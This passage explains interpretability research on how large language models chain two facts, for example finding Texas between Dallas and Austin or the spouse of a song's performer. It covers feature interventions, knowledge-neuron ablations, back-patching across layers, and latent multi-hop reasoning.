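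Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such a chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same kind of learned features that Anthropic used to study 36 + 59. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned to associate Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin.

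The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged. In the most direct test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features identified with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is like swapping the borrow in a subtraction, because changing an intermediate quantity changed the answer as expected from the proposed steps.

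Even in this example, the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin as well as the two steps. The features only approximate the model's workings, although Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the model itself. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose successful cases to present.

If a model answers a question by chaining facts, impairing its recall of those facts should also impair its reasoning. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested this on three models with seven or eight billion weights. Its questions each combined two facts, such as who manufactures the Holden Caprice (General Motors) and who chairs that company. Zeroing the knowledge neurons for both facts lowered accuracy by 30 to 63 percentage points, while zeroing random neurons lowered it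 by 3 to 12 points.

Part of this effect is expected because the method selects second-fact neurons that raise the probability of the final answer. The neurons for the first fact are more informative, since the method selects them for promoting "General Motors", which isn't the answer. Zeroing these alone caused a drop of 18 to 25 points. Fartale and colleagues found almost no effect of recall components on reasoning, but some of their reasoning questions supplied the facts. In one, the prompt includes the facts that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, and the model has to name the continent where Paris lies. Recall and reasoning may look separate when the model doesn't need to recall the facts.

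### A second step that comes too late

When a question chains two facts together, the model can't look up the second until it has found the first, and by then the vectors have passed through many of its layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this problem in six Llama and Pythia models. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions it could answer by a shortcut, for example without being given the song's name. They then compared the questions it answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

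To read what a vector represented, they copied it into another prompt, which consisted of names followed by short descriptions, and had the model describe it. At the last token of "Imagine", this produced the connecting entity, here Lennon, in 41% to 78% of cases. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the connecting entity first appeared there at layer 8.9 on average when the model went on to answer correctly, and the final answer first appeared at the last token of the prompt at layer 13.5. When the model failed, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. The connecting entity appeared later in failed cases in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two, so a late first step can't fully explain the failures.

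Biran and colleagues suspected that the layers reached after the first step sometimes lack the second fact. They tested this by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position, which lets the model use its earlier layers again. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. These figures are upper limits on what is achievable in practice, because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and some may have produced the right answer by luck.

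These results complicate the idea that facts belong to early layers and calculations to late ones. In a two-step question, the model usually looks up the second fact at the last token and in middle-to-upper layers, close to where GPT-J computes sums. In all six models, feed-forward layers also promoted the final answer more often than attention did when the model answered correctly. Where a step happens may therefore depend partly on when its input becomes available. The model can look up a single fact from the subject's name, but it can't compute a sum until attention has brought the two numbers together, or look up a second fact until it has found the first. Measuring the late share for two-step questions would test this explanation. If the share rose well above 4.2%, the gap between facts and arithmetic in GPT-J would partly reflect the order of the steps.

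A model can also avoid the problem by writing down the intermediate answer. Once it has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the input, and the second lookup can start from the lowest layer. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* reports that in Mistral-7B, one of the models tested, the neurons for the first fact were 11% less active in a two-step question than when the model had to recall that fact alone. When worked examples encouraged the model to reason in writing, those neurons were 17% more active.

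Newer models can often answer such questions without written steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports success with chains of two and three facts, and finds that performance on two-step questions improves smoothly when the prompt repeats the question or includes meaningless filler tokens. Extra tokens give the model more positions to work at, but they can't send a late layer's result back to an earlier layer, because information moves only upwards through the layers within a single run. Repetition must therefore help in some other way, perhaps by letting the model complete the first lookup at a lower layer, so that more of its stored facts are still available for the second.
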